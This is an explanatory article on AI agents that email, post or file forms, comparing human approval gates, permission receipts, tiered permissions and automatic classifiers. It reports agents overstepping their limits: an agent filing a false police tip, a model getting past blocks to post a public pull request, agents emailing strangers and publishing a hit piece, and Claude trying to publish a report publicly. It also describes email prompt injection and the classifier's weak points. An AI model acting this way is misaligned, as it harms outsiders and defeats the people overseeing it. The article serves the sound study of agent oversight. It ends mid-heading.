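# AI agents that publish or contact outsiders, and the use of people as intermediaries

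## Agents, outside channels and human intermediaries

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that uses tools to work toward a goal over many steps. While a chatbot only answers its user, an agent can open a web page, edit a file or send an email, read the result, and go on to the next action. People already use agents to make dinner reservations, plan travel and manage overfull inboxes, according to Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). Google, Perplexity and Anthropic offer browser software that lets a model click through websites and fill in forms for its user, as the law professor Anat Lior notes in PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police reveals how digital agents*.

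The same tools let an agent write to strangers. In July 2026 an Anthropic model filed a false witness tip on a Philadelphia police website during a test, and on Christmas Day 2025 an agent in a public experiment sent an unwanted thank-you email to the programmer Rob Pike. One proposed solution is to keep the agent private and allow only a person to publish or send what it writes. Whether that helps depends largely on what the person does.

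### From a prompt to a sent email

A language model on its own only produces text. Ordinary software around the model turns some of that text into actions through a mechanism called a tool call or function call. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. One of its sample tools sends email and takes two inputs, a recipient and a body. A user could, for example, ask a model with this tool to tell Bob that the meeting has moved to Thursday.

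1. The application passes the request to the model, together with a list of the tools on offer. Each entry gives the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it needs.
2. The model returns a short piece of text in a fixed format. It names the email tool and fills the blanks with Bob's address and a sentence about Thursday. Nothing has happened yet.
3. The application reads this text and runs its own code, which hands the message to a mail server. Now the email leaves.
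4. The application reports the result back to the model.
5. The model writes a closing reply to the user, saying that the email is on its way to Bob, or it makes another tool call and the loop goes round again.

OpenAI tells developers, "When the model calls a function, you must execute it." The application therefore sends the email, and its developer decides what happens between the model's call and its execution. The code can send the email immediately, check the recipient's address against a list of permitted recipients, or show a person the draft and wait for approval. Developers can also restrict the model to a subset of its tools for a given request, and a model without an email tool cannot send email this way.

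An agent without an email tool may still be able to send email. Some agents control a whole computer, and their tool calls are clicks and keystrokes in an ordinary browser. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode and found that the agents had written to Pike this way, through the normal Gmail page. He first thought the organisers should have disabled the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with free use of a browser could register for webmail somewhere else. Removing a tool does not prevent an action if the agent can do the same thing with a more general tool.

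### The channels

A channel is any route by which an agent's words or actions reach someone. The recipient is often a third party, meaning a person or organisation outside the task that did not agree to deal with the agent. A mistake that is trivial in one channel can be serious in another, mostly because of how far it spreads and whether anyone can undo it.

| Channel | How far the message spreads | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears the harm if it is wrong |
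|---|---|---|---|
| Public post | To anyone, including people who copy it | The account holder can delete the post but not the copies | Readers, and anyone whom the post names |
| Public code repository | To a smaller, expert public that reuses what it finds | Maintainers can close or remove a contribution, but others may already have used it | Maintainers who must examine it, and people who build on it |
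| Email | To the recipients, and to anyone they forward it to | Rarely; the usual remedy is another email | The recipient, who loses time or acts on an error |
| Web form | To the office or database behind the form | Only if that office finds the entry and removes it | Staff who process it, people with real claims, anyone whom it names |
| Message to a colleague | To one person or a workplace group | Often, by deleting it or explaining | A colleague, who at least knows what the work is |

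OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the well-documented case behind the repository row. One of the company's internal models posted a result to a public contest in training small language models quickly. It did so through a pull request, which is a proposal to add code to a shared project. OpenAI closed the request soon afterwards, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record entries cite it. One of the six came from an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same contest. Nobody seems to have been harmed, since the idea was good and the other contestants credited it, but a confidential result would have spread just as easily.

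Emails don't reach a public audience, but correcting one interrupts the recipient a second time. Willison (2026) quotes an account of an agent that ordered goods from suppliers and, after making mistakes, often sent them several messages headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. The suppliers had taken no part in setting up the experiment.

A web form filled in wrongly can do harm even though few people see it, because the office behind the form exists to act on what arrives. Lior worries in PhillyVoice about false reports that use up police time and benefit applications that contain wrong information. She also points out that if agents carried out a million tasks a day and went wrong once in 10,000, they would make about 100 errors daily. Her figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real rate, but they show why an error rate that one user would never notice can still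 matter to the people who receive the errors.

A message to a colleague is the mildest of the five, because the colleague can ask what it means and the person who runs the agent probably works nearby. The message can still become public if the colleague forwards it.

### Scope, and how agents leave it

An agent's scope is the set of channels, recipients and actions that its instructions and permissions allow. An instruction is text the model receives, such as an order to post results only in the company chat. A permission is a software setting, such as which accounts the agent can log in to. The model may fail to follow an instruction, but a permission holds as long as the software enforcing it has no gap. Kok Tin Gan, who heads the security firm NyxLab, told Fortune (2026) that safety increasingly means governing "what authorities they possess, which actions require approval" and how agents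 stay within scope.

An agent sometimes exceeds the scope its operator (the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it) intended because nobody stated the limit. The instructions behind the false police tip ruled out logging in, creating accounts and buying things, but did not mention submitting a form. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a group of agents in a laboratory for two weeks. They told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It answered the same messages repeatedly because the instruction gave no stopping point. The researchers revised the wording over several days and eventually restricted the agent to unread mail.

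Better instructions would have fixed that problem. Anthropic said something similar about more serious incidents in 2026, in which its models reached real companies' systems during tests. The Decoder reports that the company thinks a prompt stating clearly what was in scope and what was off limits might have prevented all of them. This is an optimistic assessment by the company of its own failure. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* argues that nobody can write reasonable rules for every situation, since lawmakers would have done so long ago if it were possible. Lior suggests that operators tell agents what they may do as well as what they may not, which avoids part of this difficulty. An omission from a list of permitted actions only stops the agent from doing something useful, while an omission from a list of forbidden actions lets it do something harmful.

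Other departures begin when two instructions conflict. In the repository case, OpenAI had told its model to post results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The contest's instructions were to submit results as a public pull request, and the model followed those. Conflicts like this are hard to find in advance. The standing instructions that developers give a model can be as long as a book chapter, and O'Reilly doubts that anyone can find every conflict in them, even before the agent reads a web page that contains more instructions.

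But OpenAI had also set up software restrictions to block outside access, and the model got past them. Confusion over which of two instructions to follow might explain why the model tried to post, but not why it continued after the software blocked it.

That second part of the story belongs with the cases in which an agent disregards a limit it was given. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits fake murder tip* reports a plainer example, in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. "Disregards" here describes the outcome, not a motive. One mundane cause is that the agent loses track of the instruction as the work goes on. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember made them keep to their limits for longer.

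The remedy depends on which of these has happened. If nobody stated the limit, someone can state it, and if instructions conflict, the operator can say which takes priority. If an agent has crossed a clear limit, adding another sentence to the prompt is a weak response, and the limit has to be enforced through permissions or by a person.

### Three arrangements

A human intermediary is a person through whom the agent's output must pass before it reaches anyone else. There are two quite different ways to give a person that position, and they are easiest to understand when compared with having no intermediary.

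| Arrangement | Who reads the text beforehand | Who sends it | Whose name appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | Possibly nobody | Software, as soon as the model makes the tool call | That of the account the agent uses: its own, its operator's or its user's |
| The agent proposes and a person approves | The approver, if they do read it | Software, once the person agrees | That of the account connected to the agent |
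| The agent writes and a person relays | The person relaying, if they do read it | That person | That person's |

When an agent sends a message itself, the sender's name can mislead readers about who is responsible. AI Village, the experiment that produced the email to Pike, gave each agent an account named after its underlying model. Willison called this a bad design choice because some readers blamed Anthropic, the model's maker, for an experiment that the non-profit Sage was running.

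The middle arrangement relies on an approval gate, where the agent proposes an action and software carries it out only if a person agrees. *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* (2025) describes a gate that Anthropic built into its Chrome extension, which asked the user to confirm before the model published something, made a purchase or shared personal data. Such a gate covers only the actions its designers listed.

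A gate differs from an arrangement in which the agent decides when to ask for help. In the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, the agents answered routine email themselves and passed odd or suspicious messages to their human owners, so the model selected which messages a person saw. The researchers judged their agents to be at L2 on an existing six-level scale of autonomy that runs from L0 to L5. An agent at L2 can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone, while an agent at L3 can also recognise when a situation is beyond it and hand control to a human. The agents in the study could send email but could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. If the researchers are right, an agent that chooses when to ask will miss some of the cases where asking matters most. A gate avoids this failure because the software stops every action of the listed kind, regardless of how the model assesses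 it.

In a relay, a person sends or posts the model's text to others through their own account. Relays are common where the agent is in private use, meaning that only named users see its output and it cannot reach anyone else. Telling an agent not to contact outsiders does not make its use private if it is still able to. After the complaints about the Pike email, AI Village instructed its agents not to send unsolicited messages, but they were not in private use because they still had a computer with an internet connection. Relays can also happen outside private use, since a person can paste text from an agent that has its own email account.

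### Review and transmission

Reviewing a message means checking whether it is true, suits the occasion and is going to the right person, while transmitting it just means sending it. Nobody needs this distinction in ordinary correspondence, because the person who sends a message usually wrote it and knows what it says. But when a model writes the message, a person can send it without reviewing it.

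If the meeting in the earlier email to Bob has moved to Friday, the model's draft gives the wrong day, Thursday. One user copies the draft into her own mail program and sends it without checking it, so Bob gets the wrong day from a colleague he trusts. This is an unreviewed relay, because she transmitted the message without reviewing it. Another user sees the draft in an approval window, changes the day to Friday and approves it, and software then sends it from a shared office address. A person reviewed this second message, but it looks less human to Bob than the unchecked one.

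A human sender adds a name and a decision to contact this particular person, but neither is a check on the content. An approver's click is also poor evidence of a check, because the software can record that the person agreed but not whether they read the message first.

Review also depends on how much the reviewer sees. OpenAI found that each step in a long task can look acceptable even when the steps together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. It responded with an automatic monitor that follows the whole task and can pause the session and alert the user. Software can therefore act as a reviewer, and a person who approves one email at a time may see less than this monitor does.

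### Three views of what to do

Some people want a person between the agent and the public. Willison says that experiments like the one with the suppliers should keep their human operators involved in any outbound action that affects other people. He had argued earlier that humans should be the ones to decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

Another approach relies on fixed limits, which are permissions that close a channel altogether, and automatic checks, which are software that stops an action without waiting for anyone to read it. OpenAI's monitor is an automatic check. Anthropic chose a fixed limit when it cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

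A more permissive view would allow agents to contact people directly, provided that the message is labeled as coming from an AI and an identifiable owner answers for it. AI Village came close to this. Its email to Pike included a notice that he was dealing with an AI system, and Willison reprints a reply from Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator. Binksmith explained that the agents had email accounts because the project aimed to observe how well they perform real-world tasks, which they could not attempt without some way to interact with the outside world.

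## The case for private use with a person between the agent and the public

A month before Rob Pike received his email, AI Village published a post about some 300 messages from its agents to NGOs and games journalists. Most of the messages contained errors. Willison thinks the post overlooked the main problem. He writes that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the fault lies in "letting them send unsolicited email to real people" when nobody has reviewed it.

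A better model would not remove this objection. Pike's furious reply did not dispute any facts in the message, and smoother prose probably would not have pleased him, because an experiment he had nothing to do with had taken up his time. Willison concludes that contacting a stranger "needs to remain a uniquely human decision, driven by human judgement."

The practical argument is that a person who looked at the email would probably have stopped it. There is also a moral argument, that an agent has no business taking up a stranger's time, even with an accurate and polite message. Binksmith replied mostly to the practical argument. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, though he conceded that the project probably should have told its agents to stop sooner. He may well be right about how little time was wasted, but that doesn't answer the moral objection, because the time belonged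 to other people.

The moral part does not specify how closely a human decision must be tied to each message. AI Village's staff made a decision when they gave the agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. Businesses send automated mail every day without anyone approving each copy, but somebody has usually chosen the recipients and the wording. Willison's principle seems to require that a person make at least those two choices, which an operator who supplies only a goal has not done.

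### A person who can explain the work

Open-source software projects have adopted a stricter rule, for more practical reasons. Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) a surge of poor contributions made with coding agents, more than the volunteers could keep up with reviewing. Matplotlib therefore began to require a human in the loop for new code, "who can demonstrate understanding of the changes." The hit piece came from an agent whose contribution Shambaugh had closed.

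Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* makes contributors responsible for whatever they submit, and bars agents from opening pull requests, reporting problems or commenting. It also bars people from submitting AI output they do not fully understand, and from using AI to solve problems they could not have solved themselves. Contributors may use AI to understand existing code, to look for ideas, and to translate or proofread their own comments, as long as the wording stays close to the original.

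Matplotlib requires contributors to understand the patches they submit. A rule requiring only that a human open the pull request would be much weaker, because people could paste in an agent's code under their own name without understanding it. Shambaugh says that people copying and pasting AI output were the original problem, before agents started to act alone. A contributor can produce a patch with very little effort, but a volunteer still has to read all of it. Requiring contributors to understand the patch first moves some of the checking back to the person who wants the change.

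Other projects have similar rules. Webpack's *AI Usage Policy* requires contributors to read all model-written code and text before they ask anyone else to, and to be able to answer questions about it during review. NumPy's *AI Policy* also requires people to explain their code, and forbids them to have AI write the explanation. Without that ban, a contributor could pass off the agent's account of the patch as their own understanding. The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches computing skills, bars all contributions by agents in its *Generative AI Contributions Policy*, because agents work without human involvement after the opening prompt. It still allows its own conventional automated workflows.

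These policies show what maintainers want, but not whether contributors comply. Maintainers can't see whether a contributor understood a patch before submitting it. Matplotlib asks contributors to disclose their use of AI and may ban those who do harm with it, but it still relies heavily on contributors being honest and reviewers asking a few good questions.

### What the person prevents

A person between an agent and the public can limit harm in seven ways, some of which work even if the person is not very attentive.

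The simplest protection is that the agent has no direct side effects, meaning changes outside its own workspace such as a sent email or a filed form. In private use, a mistaken draft is only text that the user can delete. This protection also covers mistakes nobody predicted, because designers do not have to list the dangerous actions in advance, but it works only if the agent really cannot act outside its workspace.

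Having a person send each message reduces the volume, because people are slower than agents. The agent that wrote to Pike sent three thank-you emails in half an hour and then began looking for a fourth recipient. An operator could run a hundred such agents at once, but a person who spends two minutes on each message can send only 30 an hour. The effort also gives the person a reason to consider whether a message is worth sending.

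While a draft waits for a person to review it, new information can arrive. For example, the meeting might move to Friday, or a colleague might point out that the customer has already received a reply. If someone finds an error in one draft, they can hold back the others. Delay is a drawback when a message is urgent, and it helps little if the user sends all the drafts unread at the end of the day.

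The person can also change the recipient. A message reporting an unverified suspicion of a crime could do serious damage if an agent submits it to the police, but the same message could do almost none if the user shows it to a supervisor who knows how to check it. Or the person can decide that nobody should receive the message. Willison's argument depends heavily on this protection, because an agent can find somebody's address without having a good reason to use it.

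Most people take human review to mean checking the content. The reviewer compares the draft with its sources and looks for false claims, confidential details and promises nobody can keep. Unlike delaying messages or sending fewer of them, this can improve the message itself, but only if the reviewer has the time and expertise to find problems.

Some drafts are accurate but wrong for the occasion, and a person may catch this when the model does not. Matplotlib, for example, reserves some easy problems for newcomers learning to contribute, and closes AI-generated pull requests for them. An agent that solved one of these problems, even perfectly, would take away a newcomer's chance to learn. An agent could in principle find Matplotlib's reason, because it is written down, but many organisations have no written record that two departments are in a dispute or that a client has just lost a relative.

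Finally, a person can take responsibility for the message under their own name. Someone who expects questions about it has a reason to check it before sending, and a recipient who finds an error knows whom to ask for a correction. Webpack's policy always treats the contributor as the author, no matter how much of the code a model wrote. A person with a reputation in a project also loses more from a ban than an agent's operator who can open another account.

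### How many errors get out

An inattentive person still slows the agent down and reduces its volume, so even poor review might leave much of the benefit in place. A short calculation gives a sense of the size:

Errors that get out = drafts sent × share seriously wrong × (1 − share caught)

Suppose an agent gives a user 200 drafts to send, and 5% of them, or 10 drafts, are seriously wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the bad drafts lets 2 through. An agent without an intermediary might post 2,000 messages in the same period. These numbers are only illustrative.

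| Arrangement | Messages drafted | Seriously wrong | Share caught | Errors that get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews carefully | 200 | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| A person reviews poorly | 200 | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| A person relays without reading | 200 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| The agent posts directly | 2,000 | 100 | 0% | 100 |

Careful review cuts errors by a factor of fifty compared with direct posting. The lower volume reduces them by a factor of ten, and the reviewer's checking reduces them by a further factor of five. Supporters of private use can therefore concede much of the criticism of careless reviewers, because even a person who reads nothing lets through 90 fewer errors than an agent posting alone.

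But a software limit of 200 messages would produce the same tenfold reduction without involving a person. The reviewer's checking adds only the further fall from 10 errors to 2, or to 8 if the reviewer is poor. The lower volume also blocks good messages, since 1,710 of the 1,800 unsent ones would have been fine. The loss depends on whether anybody wanted them. It is close to zero for unsolicited thank-you notes but could be large for replies to people waiting for help.

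The share of messages that are seriously wrong also falls less than the total number does. If reviewers discard the bad drafts they find and never discard a good one, about 1% of messages are seriously wrong after careful review. After poor review the figure is about 4%, only slightly below the 5% for an agent that posts directly. When review is poor and volume is low, the main change is that fewer people receive messages of roughly the same quality.

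The calculation treats every error as equally harmful, which is rarely true. Nine of the 10 bad drafts might each waste five minutes of somebody's time, while the tenth accuses a named person of a crime. A reviewer might stop eight of the 10 but miss the accusation, which would do the most harm. Some serious errors are easier to notice than minor ones, as an accusation probably would be, but others are harder, such as a plausible but wrong dose in a letter about medicine.

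It also treats the errors as independent, so that catching one doesn't affect whether the reviewer catches the next. But an agent that has the wrong day for a meeting will repeat it in every invitation. A reviewer who knows the right day will stop all 10 invitations, and one who doesn't will stop none. If four reviewers in five know the day, an average of 2 errors per batch still get through, but each batch has either none or 10.

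The share of problems a reviewer catches may also change with the workload. At two minutes each, 200 drafts take just under seven hours to read and 2,000 take almost 67. A reviewer who has to read 2,000 drafts in a week will hurry, so an 80% catch rate on 200 drafts gives little reason to expect 80% on 2,000.

### The permission receipt

If some errors do far more harm than others and reviewers have limited time, someone has to decide in advance which actions need a person's attention. Tsipursky, in *A Democracy That Uses AI Agents Needs Permission Receipts*, proposes that institutions write this down before they deploy an agent. A permission receipt is a document of about one page that managers can understand without reading a technical diagram. It states what the agent can read and change, whom it can contact, which services it can use, how much it can spend and when its login credentials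 expire. It also lists the actions that a named person must approve.

Tsipursky gives examples for three kinds of institution.

| Institution | What the agent may do | What the receipt rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Summarise public documents and draft a newsletter | Publishing unsupervised, exporting donor lists, sending messages to outsiders |
| Newsroom | Help to research source material | Bypassing identity checks, changing a published article without an editor |
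| Local government | Sort routine inquiries about services | Changing benefits decisions, voter records or public notices |

The nonprofit's receipt comes close to private use. Its agent reads and drafts, and the staff decide what is sent outside the organisation. The receipt does not require the same scrutiny for every action. Tsipursky accepts that approvals slow work down and would let a draft summary of a public meeting go through quickly, but he would require independent human authorisation for a payment, a permanent change to a record, access to private data, or a message in the name of a trusted organisation.

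He also insists that software enforce the limits, because a policy memo will not stop an agent. Each agent should have its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, and staff should be able to cut off its access immediately. He recommends drills in which the agent faces contradictory instructions, someone impersonating a user, or a tempting shortcut, to check that it stops or asks for help.

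Tsipursky, who runs a consultancy and is writing an opinion article, offers no trial in which receipts reduced errors, but his proposal is usefully detailed. A rule such as "A human will review important messages" does not specify which messages, which human or what happens when that person is away. A receipt settles the first two by listing the permitted contacts and naming the approver, and a manager filling it in will probably notice that the third is unresolved. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out that much of the research on agent security has left such policies to product developers. A receipt lets the institution whose name will appear on the message decide instead.

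Nelson (2026), *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes using cryptography for a similar purpose. Before the agent acts, the user digitally signs a record of its scope and time window. The system then publishes the record to a log that permits additions but no changes. Users would not have to trust the operator as much, because only their own signature could authorise the agent. The document is an Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. The signature would show what the user had permitted, but someone else would have to check whether any particular message was true.

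Receipts of either kind depend on approval gates in the right places. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization boundaries* warn programmers that approval exists only where somebody builds it. In their example, a program enters students' grades into a course website. A coding agent's permission prompts apply to the agent's own tool calls, so they never appear when this separate program connects to the website. The operating system can restrict what the program reaches, but it cannot check whether a grade is right. If the program runs overnight, nobody is at the keyboard to ask.

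### What the laboratories' products ask users to confirm

AI companies already require a person to approve or supervise many of their agents' outside actions. For Operator, an early browser agent, OpenAI ranked actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. In the *Operator System Card*'s example, searching for shoes online is harmless but buying the wrong pair is a nuisance, so completing a purchase required safeguards such as the user's explicit confirmation. When OpenAI released Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, the company said that sending an email needed "active supervision" and that the agent would refuse high-risk actions such as bank transfers, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT*.

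OpenAI has since replaced that product with ChatGPT Work, but the approach has become more detailed. The June 2026 version of *Computer use*, OpenAI's guide for developers building agents on its models, sorted actions into three levels.

| What the user does | Examples |
|---|---|
| Takes over and performs the step | The final step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning or a paywall |
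| Confirms immediately beforehand | Sending, posting or submitting anything to a third party; financial transactions; deleting data; changing who has access to an account |
| Gives permission once, in the original request | Logging in to a site that the user named; uploading files; sharing sensitive data for a use that the user explicitly approved |

Speaking to outsiders on the user's behalf is therefore in the same group as moving money. Under this guide, a user who has already told the agent to "email the supplier" should still be asked to confirm before the email is sent. OpenAI advises developers to let the agent finish all the safe work and pause just before the risky step, so that the user can judge an actual message instead of a plan to write one. The request should explain the action and its risk. Typing sensitive data into a form counts as sharing it, so the agent should ask first.

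The guide also says that only the user's direct instructions count as permission. If a web page or incoming email contains an instruction to forward a file, the agent should treat it as untrusted text. This protects the human decision from outsiders who can write text that the model reads.

The guide includes text that developers can paste into an agent's instructions. These instructions alone do not create an approval gate, because the model still determines when to request approval. The guide also recommends blocking every website and action not on a permitted list, a restriction that does not depend on the model's judgement.

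OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission settings for users, ranging from asking before every action, including reading, to allowing all supported actions without further prompts. Its examples of actions that may need additional review include sending an email, a comment or an invitation. Users cannot choose the most permissive setting for their whole account, but they may be able to choose it for a particular app, in which case no person has to approve each message. ChatGPT may also refuse a sensitive action without offering the user a choice.

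The default for text messages is more specific. ChatGPT asks the user to approve both the message and its recipients before sending anything through Apple Messages, according to the August 2026 entry in OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*. The user can then correct the wording or notice that the message is addressed to the wrong group. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a similar request before ChatGPT shares sensitive information, with an explanation of what will go where and why.

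Agents hand some steps back to the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains that when a task required a login, the agent paused and asked the user to take control of its browser, and it took no screenshots while the user typed a password. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, which can ask businesses for quotes, uses a secure sign-in form instead, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that its reviewer sometimes could not take over when prompted because the interface had frozen. According to the same review, ChatGPT asks separately for permission to visit a website and permission to do something consequential there.

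This scheme suits agents less well when they work unattended. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes company agents that can run in the cloud on a schedule and ask for approval "when needed." Such an agent could wait until morning for approval, but a company that wants the work finished overnight has a reason to let it take more actions without asking.

Anthropic's Chrome extension came with the approval gate described earlier. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* also describes a "Manually approve" mode for people who want to review every action, and recommends always confirming sensitive or high-risk tasks. This leaves much of the decision about oversight to the user. Google has also announced a personal agent, Gemini Spark, with connections to Gmail, Calendar and Docs, but Willison described it as still upcoming.

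### A model with a human publisher

Anthropic has also tried having a model write for the public while employees do all the publishing. In January 2026, it retired Claude Opus 3, a model from 2024. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company interviewed the model about its preferences before retiring it. Opus 3 answered that it would like to share its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users, and Anthropic suggested a blog. This became a newsletter called Claude's Corner, with an essay planned every week for at least three months.

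Anthropic staff review each essay and post it by hand. They do not edit the essays, and the company says it will have "a high bar" for vetoing any content. Anthropic also says that it does not necessarily endorse the essays' claims and that the model does not speak on the company's behalf.

This arrangement has most of the protections. The model cannot publish anything itself, a person reviews each essay first, and readers choose to visit, so nobody receives unsolicited mail. Weekly essays over three months come to about 13, few enough for someone to read every line. If 5% of them were seriously wrong, as in the earlier calculation, the expected number of seriously wrong essays would be below one even without a review.

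The content check is deliberately weak, however. A reviewer may not edit an essay, only post it or block it, and the bar for blocking is high, so blocking is rare. An essay with a dangerous passage would presumably be blocked, but one that has a wrong date or misdescribes somebody's research would probably go out as the model wrote it, even if the employee who posted it had noticed the mistake.

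## The case against routing everything through a person

A human publisher can easily handle one essay a week. But a busy coding agent can ask its user for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, and a user who has to approve them all may not review them well. Supporters of fixed limits and automatic checks would therefore ask people only about rare, serious actions, while supporters of labelled agents would let those agents write to the public without asking first.

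### The cost of asking

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why the company looked for an alternative. People who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention, and they accept 93% of the requests. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, adds that users can't start a large task and walk away if the agent will soon stop to ask a question.

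Users who tired of the permission requests could either run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do little damage, or switch off the permission checks. A sandbox needs new configuration for each capability and fails whenever the agent needs a network connection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

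The best argument for automatic checks is probably that, for a user who has turned everything off, the alternative is no check at all, not the careful reader critics have in mind. Anthropic also reports that teams using its automatic mode complete about 25% more code contributions, although the teams that chose it may have differed from the others to begin with.

### Tiered permission

Tiered permission means applying stricter rules to riskier actions, as OpenAI's three levels of confirmation do. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a simple version, in which users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user might let the agent read a calendar without asking but require approval before it sends an invitation.

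An email agent could have five tiers:

| What the agent tries to do | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | The agent goes ahead | Reading alone sends nothing out |
| Save a draft | The agent goes ahead | The user can delete it |
| Send to a known contact | Software checks the message, then sends it or holds it for the user | Most of this mail is routine, and the contact can ask what it means |
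| Send to a stranger | The user sees the message and the address, and decides | The stranger never agreed to deal with the agent |
| Forward a password-reset email | Software always refuses | Whoever receives it could take over the user's account |

In an invented example, an agent takes 100 actions in a day: 70 reads, 20 drafts, eight messages to known contacts and two to strangers. If the user has ten minutes to review them, asking about every action leaves six seconds for each. Asking only about the messages to strangers leaves five minutes for each, minus any time spent on actions the software holds back. Someone who wants more careful human review might therefore want the agent to ask for approval of fewer actions.

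Users seem to check more carefully when an agent asks less often. Claude Code has a Plan Mode, which shows the user a plan at the start to edit and approve. Anthropic says users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. This suggests that users read the plans, though it doesn't show that they catch more dangers, since someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design. Outgoing messages are a harder case, because a user who approves a plan to email a supplier hasn't yet seen the email.

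The last row of the table comes from the software writer Martin Fowler, who warns in *Agentic Email* (2026) that an outsider could write to an email agent and persuade it to forward a password reset. Letting an agent read email freely is therefore riskier than it looks, because incoming mail can contain instructions. The danger comes from having untrusted text, sensitive information and a way to send messages out together, a combination Willison named the "lethal trifecta".

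Fowler describes one person who removed the third element by building an agent that can read email but has no internet connection. It leaves its drafts in a plain text file for a human to review. Fowler concedes that it can do far less than a full email agent. The set-up is also very close to private use, so people who start from fixed limits or from human review can end up building the same thing.

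### How an automatic check works

Claude Code's auto mode immediately allows actions that change nothing, such as searching files. It also immediately allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the code. A second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks most other actions before they happen.

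The classifier works in two passes. The first is fast and errs toward blocking. The second reasons about the blocked actions and releases those it classifies as harmless. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two passes together blocked 0.4%.

Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the decision. A human approver, by contrast, often gets a request in which the agent describes its own action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and hands the decision to a person, or ends the session if the agent is running where nobody can respond.

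Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode's classifier stopped it, and the user decided what to do next. The classifier also checks whether a repository is public or private before code is sent there, since code that is routine to share in a private repository can be a leak in a public one. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

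Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, after running an experiment in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans.

### What the classifier misses

An automatic check has to determine both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user agreed to it, and the second is harder to get right. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked Claude to "clean up" a code contribution, which did not give it permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

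The same mistake could happen in an email. A user tells the agent to let a client know that the team is working on a problem, and the agent promises a solution by Friday. An automatic check would find that the client is a known contact, that the user asked for the email and that the wording is polite. Only someone who knew the team's schedule would see that the user had never authorised the promise.

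*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether models take account of what the user has authorised when they judge an operation. Its main test places each of 40 scenarios in four contexts with different authorisation, for a total of 160 inputs. An automatic check that looked only at the operation would give the same answer in all four contexts. The results varied widely between models. In a further set of 24 pairs of cases, one model judged both cases correctly for only four pairs, while two others did so for 20 and 23. Another model failed to return a valid verdict on 67 of the 160 inputs, so an operator using it would also have to decide whether to allow or block an action when there is no valid verdict.

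The better scores suggest that some of this is fixable. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked Anthropic's classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public. On a fresh set of attacks, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught. However, software usually can't look up what a team has privately agreed to tell a client the way it can look up whether a repository is public.

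Software also needs rules for deciding which actions are serious, and simple rules do this poorly. In the email example, a rule that separates contacts from strangers is easy to program, but it only loosely matches how much harm a message could do. An agent that tells a colleague's manager about a suspected theft is writing to a known contact, while a reply to a stranger's question about opening hours can hardly hurt anyone. A designer could add rules for accusations, money and health, but each new rule either sends more messages to the user or relies on the software to recognise the subject.

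Anthropic supplies more than 20 blocking rules that users can change. Most people probably keep the defaults, so the company has decided for them what counts as serious. But its engineers say auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and the company still recommends that people check changes to such infrastructure themselves.

### Sage's defence of open channels

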